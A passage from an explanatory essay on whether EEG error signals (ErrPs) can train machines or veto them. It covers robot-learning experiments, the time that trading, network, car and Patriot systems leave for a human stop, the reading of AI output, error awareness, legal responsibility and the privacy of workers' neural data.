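Iturrate and colleagues had 12 people teach three devices to reach a target: a cursor on a line of nine positions, a simulated robot arm and a real one. Only the person knew where the target was. Each device began by moving at random, and an ErrP after a step counted against that step.

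The devices used Q-learning, a standard method that stores a value Q for every action a in every position s. After each step, the program updates the value:

Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α[r + γ max Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a)]

Here r is the reward, s′ is the new position, and max Q(s′, a′) is the value of the best action available from there. The learning rate α sets how far one reward can shift the stored value, so a small α limits the harm from a single false detection. The factor γ sets the weight of later rewards, which lets the program favour a step that leads to other good steps.

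The decoders classified 73–74% of steps correctly on average. With this modest accuracy, the devices reached 12 to 13 targets in each run of 100 steps, compared with about 2.3 when they moved at random. By the end of a run, the cursor took about 1.2 times the minimum number of steps, and the two robots took about twice the minimum. The robots did equally well with targets not used to train the decoder. The same decoder could not tell movement directions apart when the watcher's judgement of them was the same, so it was probably not detecting eye movements.

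Kim, Kirchner and colleagues (2017), in *Intrinsic interactive reinforcement learning*, taught a real robot arm the meaning of hand gestures. Seven people each chose their own gestures for left, right and forward. A sensor measured the position of the hand, the robot made one of three movements, and the person's brain provided the only feedback. Each person already knew what they had meant by a gesture, so nobody had to show them the right answer.

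For a given gesture, the program estimated the reward each movement would earn and the uncertainty of that estimate, then chose the movement with the highest sum of the two. This made it try movements whose rewards were still uncertain and settle on the best one as the uncertainty shrank.

The computer checked two overlapping stretches of EEG, one ending 600 ms after the robot began to move and the other ending 100 ms later. It gave a reward only if it detected no ErrP in either. Checking both stretches catches more errors but also causes more false alarms. This suited the learning program, because an undeserved reward disrupted learning more than a missing one. If the same rule were used for a veto, it would stop the machine wrongly more often.

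The robot made between four and seven wrong movements in 60. For two of the seven people, the detector caught about half of the errors, yet the robot still chose correctly 88% and 90% of the time. Used as a veto, that detector would have let about half the wrong movements through. These detection rates are rough because each is based on no more than seven errors. The robot's accuracy also partly reflects earlier training, in which the researchers gave the program three examples of each gesture with perfect feedback.

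In *Customizing skills for assistive robotic manipulators* (2021), Batzianoulis, Iwane and colleagues used ErrPs to teach a robot arm how much room to leave around an obstacle, such as a wine glass. Thirteen people started the arm with a joystick and released the joystick if they thought the arm would hit something. The computer gave each path a weight of 1 minus the estimated probability of an ErrP. It then used inverse reinforcement learning to estimate what kind of path the person preferred, and the arm adjusted its next movement to match. Learning the preference took fewer than five demonstrations.

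The live decoder was right 70% of the time when it scanned continuously. According to Batzianoulis and colleagues, controlling the arm directly with its output would have made the movements inconsistent and unreliable. The decoder also detected the ErrP an average of 0.76 seconds after the person had released the joystick. This delay would have made it useless as a stop signal but did not matter for choosing the next path.

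Two simulations from 2025 involved a harder task, in which a robot arm had to carry an object past several obstacles. Both used EEG from 12 people who had watched a different robot make errors in an earlier experiment. *Aligning Humans and Robots via Reinforcement Learning from Implicit Human Feedback* (Kim, Shin and Lee, 2025) describes the first. A program rewarded only for finishing the task and penalised for collisions never succeeded late in training. It succeeded in 39% of attempts with the EEG added, and in 54% with detailed rewards written by engineers.

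The second simulation, *Accelerating Reinforcement Learning via Error-Related Human Brain Signals*, varied the weight given to the brain signal. The success rate was 22% without the signal, 37% with a moderate weight, and 14% with a higher one. The researchers suggest that a high weight amplified the noise in the signal and made the arm too cautious. In the first simulation, however, the highest weight tested gave the best result. The two programs converted the decoder's output into reward differently, which may explain the conflict, but the conflict means that no weight is safe in general.

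Nobody watched the simulated arm, so these results show what a learning program could do with signals of this quality, not that a person would supply them. A real watcher would have to stay attentive throughout and notice each poor movement. The second program trained for 250,000 steps, with a decoded brain response at each step. At one response a second, a person would need to watch for about 69 hours.

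### The first harmful act

However good the decoder, a robot learning from ErrPs has to make a mistake before it can learn to avoid it, because the brain responds to an error only after seeing it. In the experiment by Batzianoulis and colleagues, the arm collided with the obstacle about four times per person before learning began to shape its path. That many collisions would be unacceptable if the obstacle were someone's hand rather than a wine glass.

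With a noisy detector, the robot may have to repeat a mistake several times before the average reward for that action is clearly low. If the detector catches 70% of errors, there is a 9% chance that it will miss two harmful acts in a row and give both a full reward. Exploration adds more errors, because a program that tries unfamiliar actions to see what happens will sometimes try dangerous ones.

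The robot could do its early learning in a simulator, or with soft objects in place of fragile ones, while a person watches. Fixed rules could also restrict what it may try. Batzianoulis and colleagues, for example, left obstacle avoidance to the robot's motion planner and used the brain signal to learn how cautious each person wanted the robot to be.

If the learning succeeds, the machine makes fewer errors, so a larger share of the alarms from any ErrP veto on it will be false. Good safety rules have the same effect.

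## Which automated systems leave enough time for it?

Judging by the decoders used in the glider study and with Baxter, a veto takes roughly 0.35–0.85 seconds before the machine begins to stop. The time available runs from when a person can see the error to the last moment when stopping still prevents the harm.

In the table, the trading and Patriot times come from real events, and the aircraft time comes from Somon and colleagues' simulator. The other rows are worked examples with assumed speeds and distances.

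| System | Time available | What a person can see | Can anyone undo the action? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Race between high-frequency traders | 5–10 microseconds between winner and first loser | Totals and records, afterwards | No, but the firm can trade back at a new price |
| Program running 100 commands a second on a network | 0.01 s per command | Log entries or an alert, often afterwards | Deleted files, if there is a backup; copied data, no |
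| Car at 100 km/h, obstacle 60–80 m ahead | 0.4–1.1 s before it must brake | The road and the car's movement | Not after a collision |
| Surgical instrument moving at 1 cm/s, 5 mm from a blood vessel | 0.5 s | A magnified view of the instrument | No |
| Industrial arm reaching 1 m at 1 m/s | 0.9 s before it must brake | The arm's path | Usually, if nothing is broken |
| Simulated aircraft avoiding an obstacle | About 7 s before a possible collision | The announced turn on a radar display | Yes, until the aircraft is too close |
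| Patriot battery deciding whether to fire | About 1 minute | A symbol on a radar display | Only by aborting the missile in flight |

The car, the surgical instrument and the industrial arm are borderline cases. If the obstacle is 60 metres from the car, a decoder as fast as those in the glider study would barely be in time and Baxter's would be too late. At 80 metres, both could work. Stopping can also do harm, since a car that brakes hard for no reason may be hit from behind. A surgeon usually steers the robot by hand and can stop it by holding still, so a veto would matter mainly for steps the robot performs by itself.

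Automated trading is far too fast for a human veto. *Quantifying the high-frequency trading "arms race"* (Aquilina, Budish and O'Neill, 2021) studied messages sent to the London Stock Exchange over nine weeks in autumn 2015, including failed attempts. When a quoted price goes out of date, several firms' programs race to trade at it or cancel it. The winner most often beat the first loser by 5–10 microseconds, so even a 0.35-second veto would take at least 35,000 times as long as that margin. The data are old, but *Packets, Transactions and Queues* (2026) reports gaps on the same scale between transactions on the futures exchange CME. Its leading explanation is that these gaps also come from races, though it could not confirm this.

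A veto would also protect little money in any one race, because the average race was worth only about £2. Each of the hundred largest stocks had 537 races a day, or nearly two a second across all of them. A supervisor could not judge them one by one even if the programs were paused for each decision.

On a computer network, the program in the table would run another 35–85 commands before a veto took effect. Over a one-gigabit-per-second connection, it could send out 44–106 megabytes in that time. Defensive software is easier to supervise because many of its actions are reversible. If it cuts a suspicious computer off from the network, someone can reconnect that computer, so the software could act at once and treat an ErrP as a signal to undo the action.

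### Fast actions and long faults

A machine can act too fast for anyone to stop a single action and still go wrong for long enough that a person could prevent most of the damage. If a fault does harm at a steady rate,

harm before the stop = rate of harm × (time to recognise the fault + delay in stopping it)

A faster veto reduces only the delay in stopping, so it helps little if people need minutes to recognise the fault.

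Knight Capital, an American stockbroker, had a fault of this kind on 1 August 2012, described in the US stock-market regulator's order *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (SEC, 2013). Knight was installing new software on the eight servers that split customers' orders into smaller ones and sent them to the market, but a technician missed one server, which still held a program Knight had stopped using in 2003. The new software reused a setting that had once switched the old program on. When orders with that setting reached the eighth server, the old program started and kept sending small orders without detecting that the customers' orders had already been filled.

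Knight's system made over 4 million trades from 212 customer orders in about 45 minutes, or nearly 1,500 a second. The company lost more than $460 million, an average of about $170,000 a second. At that rate, stopping the system 35–75 milliseconds sooner, which was EEG's advantage over the hand in the glider study, would have saved about $6,000–13,000, or less than 0.003% of the loss.

Knight's staff had much more time than that. An internal system sent them 97 emails naming the old program, starting at about 8:01 that morning, and the market didn't open until 9:30. Knight had not designed these messages as alerts, and staff generally did not read them when they arrived. At the opening, senior staff noticed a large position building in one account, but the account collected trades from several sources, so they couldn't quickly tell where the position came from.

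Knight's staff then tried to repair the system while it was still trading. In one attempt, they removed the new software from the seven servers that were working correctly, which activated the old program on those servers too. The SEC concluded that Knight had needed clear guidance on when to disconnect a faulty system from the market.

Knight's staff knew something was wrong but not what, and they had no rule telling them to disconnect first and investigate afterwards. An ErrP might have made up for the missing rule. If a manager's surprise at the growing position had disconnected the servers automatically, nobody would have had to decide whether the evidence justified it. But such a system would also have disconnected them after many harmless surprises, and these servers normally handled at least 1% of all trading in listed US shares.

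An automatic limit would have been simpler. Knight had set a $2 million limit on the account but had not connected it to anything that could stop orders. The unwanted positions grew by an average of $2.5 million a second, to about $6.65 billion in total. At that pace, a working limit would have stopped the orders within about a second, roughly as fast as an ErrP, without anyone having to watch.

### The Patriot incidents

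Patriot is an American air-defence system that fires missiles at aircraft and other missiles. During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, Patriot batteries shot down two friendly aircraft, a British Tornado and a US Navy F-18, killing three people.

The British Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004) covers the first incident. The Tornado was descending towards its base in Kuwait, and the electronic system that should have identified it as friendly had a fault. Its flight path met Patriot's very broad criteria for an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radar, so the Patriot crew's display showed one coming straight at them. They had about a minute to decide, and they fired.

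The missile would not have launched without the crew's decision, so a faster veto would not have helped them. They failed to recognise the error, and little on the display could have revealed it. A symbol for an incoming missile, followed by a launch against it, looks like a system working properly, so there was no reason for an ErrP. They had been trained to react quickly and trust the system. If they had taken longer to decide, the computer would probably have reclassified the aircraft as its flight path changed.

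The second incident is a better case for an ErrP. Hawley (2017), an army psychologist who had worked on Patriot for decades, describes it in *Patriot Wars*. In automatic mode, Patriot fires unless the operator stops it. After the loss of the Tornado, commanders kept the launchers on standby so that someone could double-check before a launch. Then radar interference produced a false track of a ballistic missile. The officer in charge ordered the launchers to "ready", intending only to prepare them, but the batteries were in automatic mode and the first available launcher fired. While searching for the nonexistent target, the missile found the F-18.

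Here the machine did something the officer had not intended, which can produce an ErrP. The operators could also abort a missile in flight, so a signal at launch might have saved the pilot. But the officer apparently believed a ballistic missile was coming. The launch may have surprised the officer without seeming wrong, and an operator who shared that belief would have had the same reason not to press an abort button. An army board later recommended a reprimand because the officer had not ended the engagement. Hawley thought this unfair and doubts that the launch crew ever knew for certain that they had engaged the F-18.

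The Defense Science Board (2005), a panel that advises the US defence department, counted nine engagements of enemy ballistic missiles and some 41,000 flights by friendly aircraft during the campaign. Adding the two engagements of friendly aircraft gives 11 engagements, of which 18% were errors. This is close to the error rates in ErrP experiments, so the usual problem of rare errors would be less severe for a veto that acted only after a launch.

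False stops would still be dangerous. A detector with the 13.2% false alarm rate reported by Lopes-Dias and colleagues would have aborted, on average, 1.2 of the nine justified engagements. With that detector and an error rate of 18%, a veto breaks even when shooting down a friendly aircraft is 0.85 times as bad as aborting a justified shot. Course slides from MIT OpenCourseWare (2004) put the possible deaths from not firing in the thousands, compared with fewer than ten from hitting a friendly aircraft. Thousands is a worst case, but even a much smaller number would count against the veto.

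Long waits add to the problem because boredom seems to weaken ErrPs. Hawley recalls a general asking how crews could stay alert through "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic". The signal might be weakest in that minute. The Defense Science Board recommended giving operators more oversight and control, with changes to the software, displays and training. Those changes address recognition, which was the main failure in both incidents.

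### Actions that nobody can see

An ErrP occurs only if the person perceives an event, and much of what software does is never shown to anyone. Hidden actions, simultaneous actions and totals are all problems for an ErrP-based veto.

A person's brain cannot respond to a machine action the person cannot perceive. Knight's faulty server sent its orders from inside the company's network, and someone looking at the machine would have seen nothing unusual. Showing every trade on a screen would not have solved the problem, because a display that refreshes 60 times a second would have had to show about 25 trades in each frame.

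When several actions happen simultaneously, the person may notice an error, but the computer can't identify which action caused it. Suppose ten software agents each act once a second and a supervisor can follow them all. If the ErrP locates the error only to within half a second, about five actions are possible causes. The system would have to stop all five agents or guess. It could space the actions out on the display, but then the supervisor would see some of them late.

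When a system takes many actions, designers often show only a total, as Knight's monitoring screen did. A steadily climbing total has no clear moment of error, and a decoder is likely to have trouble detecting gradual errors. Knight's screen also lagged when trading was heavy and did not display account limits, so viewers had to remember the limits to know when an account had exceeded them. A screen that turned red when the total passed a limit would give the viewer a sudden event to react to, but software that can detect the crossing can also stop the machine without waiting for the viewer's brain response.

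### Showing the action before taking it

A machine can leave time for a veto by displaying its next action and waiting, as Ferrez and Millán proposed. Displaying the action also establishes exactly when the person saw it, so the computer can use time-locked detection.

The aircraft simulator of Somon and colleagues comes close to this design. It announced each turn about 7.25 seconds before a possible collision. The display then froze, but even if it had kept moving, a one-second pause would have left more than six seconds before the obstacle. But the experiment did not test a veto, because the aircraft made the announced turn whatever the volunteer answered.

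A one-second pause would cause far more problems in some systems than in others. A robot arm that makes a movement every two seconds would do a third less work if it paused before each one. A car could announce a lane change a second early with almost no downside, but if it waited a second before emergency braking at 100 km/h, it would travel another 28 metres. A surgical robot could probably wait before a cut, though not before every small movement.

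For Patriot, a one-second delay is a small part of the minute that the Tornado's crew had. Even the ballistic missiles in the MIT slides took three to seven minutes to arrive, although crews could use only the time after detection. Longer delays can disable the system. After the F-18 incident, Patriot units could fire only with specific authorisation from the air force, which Hawley says was often too slow for ballistic missiles and effectively took Patriot out of the fight.

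A trading firm that paused for a second would lose every race to trade first unless its competitors had to pause too. Aquilina and colleagues discuss markets that process orders in batches, so that a lead of a few microseconds no longer matters. They estimate that ending these races would reduce the cost of liquidity, a large part of what investors pay to trade, by 17%. But a batch would have to last about a second to leave time for a veto, and a person would still have to judge the orders in it.

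On a network, a pause before every command would slow the program in the table from 100 commands a second to about one. Pausing only before the riskiest 1% of commands would roughly halve its speed, which may be acceptable for a company's own maintenance or defence software. The veto would not restrain attackers, who have no reason to install it.

The preview also has to show the part of the process that is going wrong. Knight could have shown the 212 customer orders in under four minutes, at one second each, but those orders were correct. The errors were in the millions of smaller orders that followed, and showing the 4 million that led to trades would have taken 46 days at the same rate.

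### Watching software agents and reading AI output

An AI agent that writes an email or changes a file can usually wait a second or more before acting, but the supervisor often needs longer than that to understand the proposed action. At four words a second, a 20-word message takes five seconds to read, and the mistake may be in the last word. An ErrP would begin only after the reader recognised the mistake.

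Zhu, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *How do Humans Process AI-generated Hallucination Contents*, recorded EEG from 27 people as they checked an AI model's descriptions of pictures. Each person looked at a picture for six seconds, then read a sentence about it one word at a time, at 750 ms per word. Half the sentences contained a hallucination, a plausible but false detail. People judged about 84% of the sentences correctly.

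When readers caught a hallucination, their brain response to the false word was larger than their response to accurate words in several periods between 50 and 750 ms. Decoders distinguished the two kinds of word with an AUC of 0.94 when trained on the same person and 0.86 when trained on the other 26. For hallucinations that readers missed, the averaged response did not differ reliably from the response to accurate words, and the decoders did no better than guessing.

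This fits the earlier evidence that a watcher has to know what was right. But each person probably missed fewer than ten hallucinations, which is very little data for a decoder. The decoders also failed to distinguish caught hallucinations from missed ones (the best AUC was 0.55), which should have been easy if only the caught ones produced a strong response. The shortage of examples may therefore explain part of the chance-level result.

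In *EEG-Based Brain-LLM Interface for Human Preference Aligned Generation*, Zhang, Shen and colleagues (2026) used EEG to reject AI output. Ten people rated AI-generated pictures as satisfactory or not, and the best decoder predicted their ratings with 81% accuracy. In a further test, the system rewrote the instructions and produced a new picture whenever the decoder judged the viewer dissatisfied. With GPT-4o, the share of satisfactory pictures rose from 65% to 92%.

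That is similar to showing an action and waiting, except that the signal starts another attempt instead of stopping something harmful. The gain was measured against the first picture, not against a system that always tried again, so it is unclear how much of it came from the EEG. As in Liu and colleagues' maze experiment, the researchers used each button press to choose the stretch of EEG (here from 2.3 to 0.3 seconds before the press), so the results don't show that the decoder could respond faster than the button.

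Finding the right moment is harder still in conversation. *Decoding Workload and Agreement From EEG During Spoken Dialogue With Conversational AI* (Mihić Zidar, Klug and colleagues, 2026) describes a decoder trained on EEG from two people watching a cursor move towards or away from a target. It classified the movements with 67% and 64% accuracy. The decoder then ran while each person talked with an AI that completed sentences with expected or odd words, such as soup that tasted of "mold". Its output fluctuated throughout and showed no clear response to those words. Two people are too few to show that the method can't work, but a decoder trained on a cursor may not transfer to language.

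Other work aims mainly to adapt or train chatbots. Gherman and Zander (2025), in *Towards neuroadaptive chatbots*, studied whether EEG could reveal error processing and moral judgement while people read text. *Decoding user satisfaction during reading of pre-defined question–answer pairs* reports that dissatisfaction with an AI's answer was accompanied by an early, brief drop in fast gamma activity, and satisfaction by a later rise in slow delta activity. The gamma result should be interpreted with particular care because muscles near the temples also produce fast activity.

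None of these experiments used EEG to stop a software agent before it acted, and no published test of such a veto was known by late 2026. A useful test would have an agent propose real changes to files, include a small share of harmful ones, and compare an ErrP veto with a cancel button during the same pause.

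## Is an involuntary brain signal a human decision?

It is clear who stopped the machine when a supervisor presses a stop button, but less clear with an ErrP veto, because the computer acts on a response the person did not choose to produce. The person may not even have noticed an error, since the brain can apparently register some errors that people are unaware of.

### Errors people notice and errors they miss

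Most of the evidence comes from people's own errors. In *An electrophysiological signal that precisely tracks the emergence of error awareness*, Murphy, Robertson and colleagues (2012) showed 26 people the names of colours, one every two seconds. They had to press a button for each word unless it repeated the previous word or appeared in the colour it named. Anyone who pressed by mistake had to press a second button as soon as they realised.

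People reported 71% of their errors. After reported errors, the Pe peaked at 487 ms on average and the second press came at 573 ms. The later the Pe, the later the press tended to be (average within-person correlation of 0.60). Unreported errors produced no visible Pe.

The Pe might have included brain activity that prepared the second press. To check this, the researchers had 14 other people do half of the task without reporting errors, and used that half to work out which parts of the EEG belonged to the Pe. In the other half, the timing of the same activity still correlated with the timing of the press, with a coefficient of 0.54.

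The ERN is less closely tied to awareness than the Pe. In *Error-related brain potentials are differentially related to awareness of response errors*, Nieuwenhuis, Ridderinkhof and colleagues (2001) asked 15 people to look away from a flash, then press a key if they thought they had looked towards it first. The participants missed about 60% of their errors. The ERN did not differ reliably between noticed and missed errors, while the Pe was much larger after noticed ones. Participants slowed down on the next trial only if they had noticed the error.

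Other researchers dispute the finding about the ERN. Wessel, Danielmeier and Ullsperger (2011), in *Error Awareness Revisited*, ran two versions of the task with 17 people each, the second closely copying the original timing and layout. Both times, the ERN was smaller after missed errors. In the second experiment it averaged 0.5 microvolts after missed errors and 1.2 after noticed ones. But the negative wave after correct responses was just as large, at 1.25 microvolts, so the ERN was a poor sign of error in that experiment. (Noticed errors had a slightly larger wave than correct responses once the researchers equalised the number of trials.)

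The way people reported errors may explain some of the disagreement. In the 2001 experiment, an error that someone half noticed counted as missed if they didn't press the key. Wessel and colleagues made people choose "right" or "wrong" after every trial. *Neural and behavioral traces of error awareness* (Kirschner, Humann and colleagues, 2020) also required a choice every time, in a number task with EEG from 32 people. The Pe was clearly larger after noticed errors. The difference in the ERN just missed statistical significance (p = 0.057), but became significant when the analysis allowed for variations in trial timing (p = 0.036). It seems likely that the ERN is somewhat larger when people notice an error but can also occur when they don't.

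People can also notice an error without producing an ERN. In *Error Awareness Can Occur in the Absence of an Error‐Related Negativity*, Dumsky, Maier and colleagues (2025) showed people a row of letters and told them to respond to the middle one. Responding to the outer letters was always wrong. In a third of trials the middle letter was hidden, so people could know they had made an error without knowing the right answer. Of 33 volunteers, 21 could reliably report these errors. Those 21 caught 82% of them and showed a clear Pe but no detectable ERN. The absence of an ERN is not certain, because the hidden-letter trials had no correct responses for comparison and the researchers used ones from another condition. When they chose different correct responses, a small negative difference appeared.

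A supervisor may be in the same position as these volunteers, knowing that a robot must never enter a certain area but not where it should have gone. A detector that relied only on the early wave might miss the supervisor's objection, even though they were fully aware of the error.

### Acting before the person has judged

A decoder that uses the early wave can act faster, but it may act before the person has judged anything. In Murphy and colleagues' experiment, the activity that makes up the Pe began to predict whether someone would notice an error only at 180 ms, well after the ERN's peak, and at first only slightly better than chance. Prediction was best at about 445 ms, at 75%. A decoder that waited for the Pe's average peak would have been less than 90 ms ahead of the key press, and filtering and computing would use up some of that lead.

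Both waves come later when people respond to a machine's error, though in the glider experiment both still peaked before the average hand movement. It is unclear how often a watcher's early peak occurs without awareness. The best evidence comes from Iwane and colleagues' cursor experiment, where the time-locked decoder detected an ErrP hardly more often after rotations people missed than when there was no rotation. A decoder that used only the first peak might give different results.

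Even a decoder that waits for the Pe does not directly measure the person's decision that an error occurred. In *Error awareness as evidence accumulation*, Steinhauser and Yeung (2012) describe noticing an error as a decision made when accumulated evidence passes the person's own threshold. On this account, the Pe reflects the evidence, not the decision. When they made people more cautious about reporting errors in an earlier experiment, people reported fewer errors, but the average Pe after errors did not shrink.

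In a veto system, an engineer sets the threshold for how much evidence of an error the decoder needs to stop the robot. If a cautious supervisor judges the evidence too weak, the decoder may still stop the robot on that same evidence, and the decision is then the decoder's even though the evidence came from the supervisor's brain.

### Does the signal have the person's authority?

An ErrP can still arguably stop a machine on the person's behalf, because the response depends on what that person knows and wants. When Kim and colleagues' volunteers taught a robot their own gestures, only they could have given the feedback. People also act on judgements they haven't put into words. A driver may brake for a child in the road before consciously thinking about the child, and few people would deny that the driver braked.

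The person can also give authority in advance. A train driver's dead man's handle stops the train if the driver lets go, even if the driver has fainted and made no decision. The driver accepted this arrangement beforehand, and stopping is usually safer. A supervisor who knows what an ErrP veto does and how often it is wrong could accept it in the same way by putting on the electrode cap.

The argument against treating an ErrP as a decision is that a veto requires a choice about whether to object, and a person cannot choose whether to produce an ErrP. A supervisor who is startled by a robot's wide swing and then sees the cable it is avoiding cannot withdraw the response. An ErrP also shows at most that the person thinks an action is wrong, not that they think the machine should stop. A driver may believe that a car has taken the wrong exit and still not want it to brake mid-turn. People often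 let small mistakes pass because interrupting would be worse than the mistake.

The second argument is stronger for individual stops. The comparison with reflex braking is weak, because the driver's response is the braking itself, and drivers can learn to restrain it. The dead man's handle is a better comparison, but it supports a narrower claim. The driver chose to use the safety device but did not choose the particular stop. An ErrP veto can be legitimate in this sense if its users freely agree to it and the stops are safe.

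The error rates also limit how well the signal represents the person's evaluation. On a reliable machine, nearly all the stops would be false. Some would follow a real surprise, but in many cases the person would probably have had no objection. The absence of a detected ErrP does not mean approval either, because the person may have looked away or the detector may have missed the response. A company therefore could not claim that a human had approved each of a machine's actions just because someone wearing an EEG cap had watched them.

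### Who answers for a false stop or a missed error?

In *Help, hope, and hype*, Clausen, Fetz and colleagues (2017) propose that every semiautonomous robot that people control through a brain-machine interface should include a veto. The Wyss Center's press release about the article, *Who is responsible if a brain controlled robot drops a baby*, describes this veto as an emergency stop. The article's example is an override that the user triggers with voluntary eye movements. Clausen and colleagues argue that someone who fails to use such a veto could be liable for the harm, as a driver may be for failing to brake.

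This reasoning does not apply to an ErrP. If a supervisor notices an error and the detector misses the response, the supervisor has not failed to do anything. If the supervisor also has a stop button, failing to press it could be a fault, provided there was time. Adding a button therefore changes who is responsible as well as how many errors get through.

A person can also be responsible because of an earlier choice. Clausen and colleagues give the example of a driver who has an epileptic seizure after knowingly failing to take medication properly. The driver cannot control the car during the seizure but could have prevented the danger. They also suggest that it may be negligent to pick up a baby with a robot that is hard to control, though not to use the same robot for safer tasks. In their view, the user is responsible only if the harm was reasonably foreseeable and the user had control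 over the risky choice.

By that standard, a supervisor who spent the shift looking at a phone could be partly responsible for a machine error that produced no ErrP. It would be harder to blame someone whose attention faded after hours of watching a reliable machine, because the employer chose the length of the shift and could have foreseen the boredom.

Responsibility for a false stop would usually lie with the manufacturer or the organisation using the system. Clausen and colleagues hold manufacturers responsible for design and for telling users about risks, though they note that the law usually tolerates some risk in a product. A detector's threshold is a design choice, and the maker can estimate from the false alarm rate how many false stops will occur in a day. An employer who installs the detector where a sudden stop could injure someone has accepted that risk. The supervisor has just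 been watching, and would share the blame only if they knowingly chose to use the system in such a place.

Clausen and colleagues suggest continuously recording all the relevant system parameters, which could help courts tell malfunction from misuse. With an ErrP veto, the record could show the decoder's score and whether the machine acted on it, but it could not reliably show what the supervisor knew. When Kirschner and colleagues used a single stretch of EEG to predict whether someone had noticed an error, their accuracy was only 64%, compared with 50% for guessing. A low score might mean that the supervisor missed the error or that noise hid the response. Because the early wave can occur without awareness, even a high score would not prove that the supervisor knowingly ignored an error.

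### Would a confirming step help?

If an ErrP only slows the machine and the person must press a button to stop it, the stop is the person's decision. The slowdown is still automatic, so whoever designed or installed it remains responsible for any harm it causes. The person also needs enough time and information to make a real choice. The Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado made the final decision themselves, but had too little information to recognise the mistake.

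Repeated false alarms could make the confirmation meaningless, because a supervisor might learn to dismiss every alarm, including real ones. It would be unfair to blame the supervisor alone for a habit caused by the system's false alarms.

Where stopping is safe, the machine could stop as soon as it detects the brain signal, then let the person decide whether to restart it. This keeps whatever speed the signal offers. The stop would be an automatic safety measure, and the person would be responsible for the restart.

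Neither arrangement helps with errors the detector misses, because the person gets no prompt. A confirmation step makes the person responsible only for the cases the detector flags. For the rest, the person needs a separate way to intervene.

### What the recordings reveal about workers

A supervisor who wears an EEG cap all day gives an employer far more information than the veto needs. The recordings may contain signs of workload, boredom, and whether the person noticed particular mistakes. In Murphy and colleagues' laboratory experiment with 26 volunteers, people whose Pe came earlier tended to notice more of their own errors (r = −0.53). An employer could try to rank workers by Pe timing, although such a small laboratory study is a weak basis for judging anyone's performance at work.

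Error responses may also reflect personality. *What We've Learned From Mistakes* (Hajcak, 2012) describes the ERN as stable over time and highly heritable, and reports a consistent link with how anxious people generally are. A link across a group is not enough to diagnose one worker, but some employers might try. An ErrP system would make such attempts easier because it collects many error responses from the same person, and averaging them removes much of the noise that limits a veto.

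Clausen and colleagues argue that users should know what data a device records and what others could infer from them. They also warn that devices often transmit biological signals wirelessly without secure protocols. The safest design would process the EEG on the cap and delete it after each decision, but that would remove evidence a supervisor might need after an accident. A compromise would keep the decoder's scores and a short stretch of EEG around each stop, and bar the employer from using them to assess staff. This would still leave no EEG from errors the detector missed.

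State laws in 2026 protect workers' neural data unevenly. California has classed neural data as sensitive personal information since January 2025, and its privacy law, which applies to larger businesses, covers their employees. Colorado added neural data to its privacy law in 2024, but that law generally excludes people acting as employees.

Since February 2025, the European Union's AI Act has banned AI systems that infer workers' emotions from biometric data, except for medical or safety reasons. A detector that only stops a dangerous machine would probably be allowed, since its purpose is safety and noticing an error is not obviously an emotion. Using the same EEG to look for frustrated or anxious employees would be much harder to defend. The EU's data protection rules also apply, and they seldom let an employer rely on a worker's consent, because the worker may not feel free to refuse.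 That is also a problem for the veto, because its authority depends largely on the supervisor having freely agreed to wear the EEG cap.
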